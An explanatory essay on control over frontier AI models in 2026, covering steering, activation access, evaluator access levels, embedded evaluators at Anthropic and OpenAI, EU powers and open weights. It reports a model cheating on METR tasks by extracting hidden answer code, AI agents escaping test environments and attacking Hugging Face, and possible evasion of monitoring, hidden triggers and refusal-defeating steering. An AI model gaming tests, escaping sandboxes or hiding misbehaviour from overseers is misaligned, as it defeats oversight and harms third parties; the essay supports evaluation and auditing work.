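Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Activation Flow could also remove a lock that a developer added on purpose, but they consider the added risk small because anyone with the model's internals and the correct answers could already fine-tune the model to similar accuracy. This argument is convincing for open-weight models but much less so for a closed flagship model that outsiders can't fine-tune, because access to its activations would give attackers a new capability.

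Providers could avoid most of that risk by offering narrow, approved interventions instead of raw activations. A provider could keep the evaluation-awareness vector on its servers and let approved testers switch it on in accounts without access to live systems. It could also limit drift along the assistant axis with a floor that customers could raise but not lower, so attackers would gain little from the control.

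Returning probe scores is risky because an attacker could reword a request until the score for "harmful" dropped. A provider could reduce the risk by reporting only a coarse warning after the reply, or by reporting only to verified customers. Each control would still need testing on every new model. A tester who relies on the provider's vector has to trust that it does what the provider claims, which is awkward when the tester is examining the provider's own model.

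Anthropic has already shown that it considers steering practical in a commercial service. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would modify queries and steer the model without telling the user, to avoid helping develop frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June. The plan resembled conditional steering with a classifier as the trigger, except that the provider would have applied it to its customers' requests.

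## Who controls frontier models as a result

Anthropic could plan to steer Claude Fable 5 without its users' knowledge because it holds the weights, runs the servers and writes the rules. Everyone else has only the control the company gives them. The table ranks five parties by what they can change in a frontier model (one of the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4).

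| Rank | Party | What it can change in a frontier model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider | Weights, activations, filters, settings on offer, retirement date | Anthropic announced the steering of Fable 5 and dropped it within 48 hours |
| 2 | Evaluators the provider invites | Test conditions inside the company, within an agreed scope | METR will probe versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
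| 3 | Large customers with special terms | Which safeguards apply, sometimes how long an old model runs | Verified organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has weaker protections than Fable |
| 4 | Ordinary API users | Input text, reasoning effort, output format | The shop's system prompt for complaints |
| 5 | People running open-weight models | Nothing in a closed model, everything in their own | Users of antirez's program steer DeepSeek V4 Flash at home |

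Evaluators rank second mostly because of what they can see. They can experiment on versions of a model that are never released to the public, but users see no difference unless the company acts on the findings. By contrast, an organisation with access to Mythos works every day with a model that has different safeguards. If the ranking counted only changes to a model in real use, large customers would rank second.

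The shop could also lose its place in the fourth row, since the provider can withdraw a control, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning. Nobody can take controls away from the people in the last row, but those controls work on a weaker model.

### What auditors miss from outside

An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10^51 possible ten-token prompts, so any set of test questions covers almost none of them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this makes query-only audits unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which ordinary test questions rarely trigger.

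An auditor who can only query a system also can't test the model separately from its filters, so they don't know what happens once somebody gets past the filters. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

With access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, auditors can run automated attacks that use the gradients to find prompt changes that make a harmful reply more likely. They can also alter the activations, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Withstanding these attacks is a harder test than withstanding prompts alone.

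Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. An auditor may need these to notice a bias in the training data, because test data can share the same bias.

Auditors with full access to a model could leak or steal it. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every other technique that full access does. They also recommend secure research sites and legal agreements like those that auditors in other industries sign.

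In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, arguing that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. An auditor can learn little about a neural network from its source code, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, but Google's argument doesn't apply to access to activations.

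A test from June 2026 shows how much an outsider can do through an API. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

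The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not trust any of these estimates.

METR caught this behaviour without looking at activations, because the model misbehaved fairly openly. If later models misbehave less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It wrote that testing before release can't determine whether they have without deep access to the company's systems. That supports Casper and colleagues' argument, which the decline in visible reasoning since then has strengthened.

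### Three levels of access for evaluators

Calls for "more access" are hard to act on when nobody has defined the term. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the details open. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
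|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions from during training, raw reasoning, a version without harmlessness training, a switch for the classifiers | System prompt, outline of training topics, performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Small updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Methods of the company's own tests, tool configurations | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
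| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits to read and change, training with a custom loss, full access to classifiers | Breakdown of training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

Steering becomes possible only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues count reading some activations as a form of grey-box access, but their grey-box level, AL2, doesn't include it.

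They recommend choosing a level according to the risk, and they think frontier companies can clearly reach AL2 now. They expect that an API on the company's own servers, non-disclosure agreements and a separation of duties would handle most of the remaining security risk. They warn that one kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator with the complete training data may still miss a backdoor that would be much easier to find in the activations, and an evaluator with access to everything still needs time to use it.

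The recommendation was more modest in January than it looks in December. Charnock and colleagues based AL2 partly on access that companies had already provided, such as the fine-tuning and log-probabilities that OpenAI sold to developers. Customers of the newest models can no longer get either, so an evaluator would now need a special arrangement. Charnock and colleagues found no precedent for AL3, since outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information and could have missed a private arrangement.

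### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until the summer of 2026, evaluators mostly received a model and tested it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got somewhat more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and see the raw chains of thought. Later, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research therefore asked for evaluators to have the same access as employees.

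Anthropic has given six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, states that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

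Their first large report shows what both terms mean in practice. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the work. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment. Eleven weeks is well over the 20 business days that no company appeared to have exceeded in January, although METR was assessing a company's research rather than a single model.

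In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the link between the evidence and its conclusion.

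OpenAI's programme divides the work among four organisations. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes them at length.

| Assessor | Question | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Public and unreleased models, versions from during training, training data, monitoring systems |
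| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests |
| Goodfire | What can interpretability reveal about training runs? | "Model internals", through Goodfire's own platform |

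Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo Research establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which is a problem because the Hugging Face incident arose before release. But Transluce will disclose which requests for more access OpenAI declined.

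In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about standards.

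Of these evaluators, only Goodfire has published terms that clearly mention looking inside the model. This presumably involves activations, but the description doesn't mention steering, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR's tools at Anthropic may also include activations, since Anthropic's staff use them to test for evaluation awareness, but the announcements don't make this clear. No evaluator at either company is publicly known to have permission to steer a model.

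Funding is another weak point. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The European Commission's powers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the examiners in their own arrangements, but they can't choose the European Union's examiner, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

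Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is broad enough to cover activations, and perhaps steering, but doesn't mention either. The Commission doesn't appear to have asked for either so far.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such testing from the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during development, the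 stage that worries Apollo Research most.

### Open weights and the gap to closed models

People who don't want to depend on any of these companies can download a model. Three of the leading open-weight models in late 2026 are Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, Large 4 from France's Mistral and Ergo from Amazon. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

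Ergo's release also gives a measure of the gap between open and closed models. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much to run but failed more than twice as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, so the best open model is probably closer to the closed models than Ergo is, but Opus 5.5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model. In April, DeepSeek estimated that it trailed by three to six months, which still seems a reasonable order of magnitude.

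A model's size limits who benefits from open weights. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion weights, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about two terabytes, fourteen times as much as Llama 3.3 70B. A hobbyist can't run it at home without compressing it drastically, so in practice full control of the largest open models goes to companies, universities and governments.

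American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this trend. They call it a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

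The chairs' concern is reasonable, but it differs from the usual worry about foreign suppliers. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep running it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides. The danger is what the developer may have trained into the weights, and a hidden trigger is hard to find even for someone who can read every activation. The chairs want to build up American open models, so they object to where the weights come from, not to publishing them.

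### Where control should lie

One large advantage of leaving control with providers is that they can correct mistakes. If users find a way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic can change a classifier on its servers for every customer. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, and a single steering vector was enough to defeat the refusals of two small open models. Safety practices also vary among developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI and to Mistral and DeepSeek, which both publish weights. But Meta, known for its open Llama models, rose from sixth place to fourth, so openness alone doesn't determine the grades.

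Provider control protects well against users but not against the provider's own errors, and the Hugging Face attack didn't involve a customer. Promises also don't bind companies much when they can narrow them later, as OpenAI seems to have done with Altman's. The safeguards protect the public only while the best open models remain clearly weaker. A lead of a few months gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but it doesn't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

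People who favour open weights point out that a provider can withdraw permission to use a hosted model, but nobody can retire a downloaded one, raise its price or remove its temperature setting. Open models have also helped research, and nearly all public knowledge of steering and probes comes from them. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box methods have been most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models. Because there are strong developers in China, France and the United States, no single government decides who may use a capable model.

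Power is still less evenly spread than this suggests. A few developers choose which weights to publish and can stop at any time, which would leave users with models that fall further behind each month. Open weights also give users no control over the closed models other people rely on, so an independent researcher who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 has a hidden ability learns little by studying Kimi's weights. Publishing weights can't be undone, which is tolerable at today's level of open models but becomes a stronger argument against publishing as they improve.

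Graded access tries to separate control over a model from possession of its weights, which the other two positions treat as one decision. The provider keeps the weights and gives evaluators, verified researchers and eventually some customers controls in proportion to the risk and to their need. Companies have already given outsiders some of this access with existing technology. Goodfire's Ember and Anthropic's steering beta let outsiders steer a model without receiving its weights, and Anthropic opened its internal data to METR for months.

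So far, only the providers set the levels of graded access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's staff and decides on every request for more access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A test is hard for others to repeat when the company has redacted the evidence. The schemes also don't help the shop, whose controls have shrunk in the same months that evaluators' access has grown.

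Of the three positions, graded access still fits the evidence best, because it is the only one that would let outsiders examine the strongest models without releasing them. It would be much more useful with a published minimum, such as AL2 for every large release and AL3 when the company's own decision depends on the result, and with funding that doesn't come from the company being examined. The European Commission could set such a minimum for models sold in Europe. Elsewhere it is up to the companies, and OpenAI's talks with Transluce about broader access in early 2027 will be an early sign of how willing they are.
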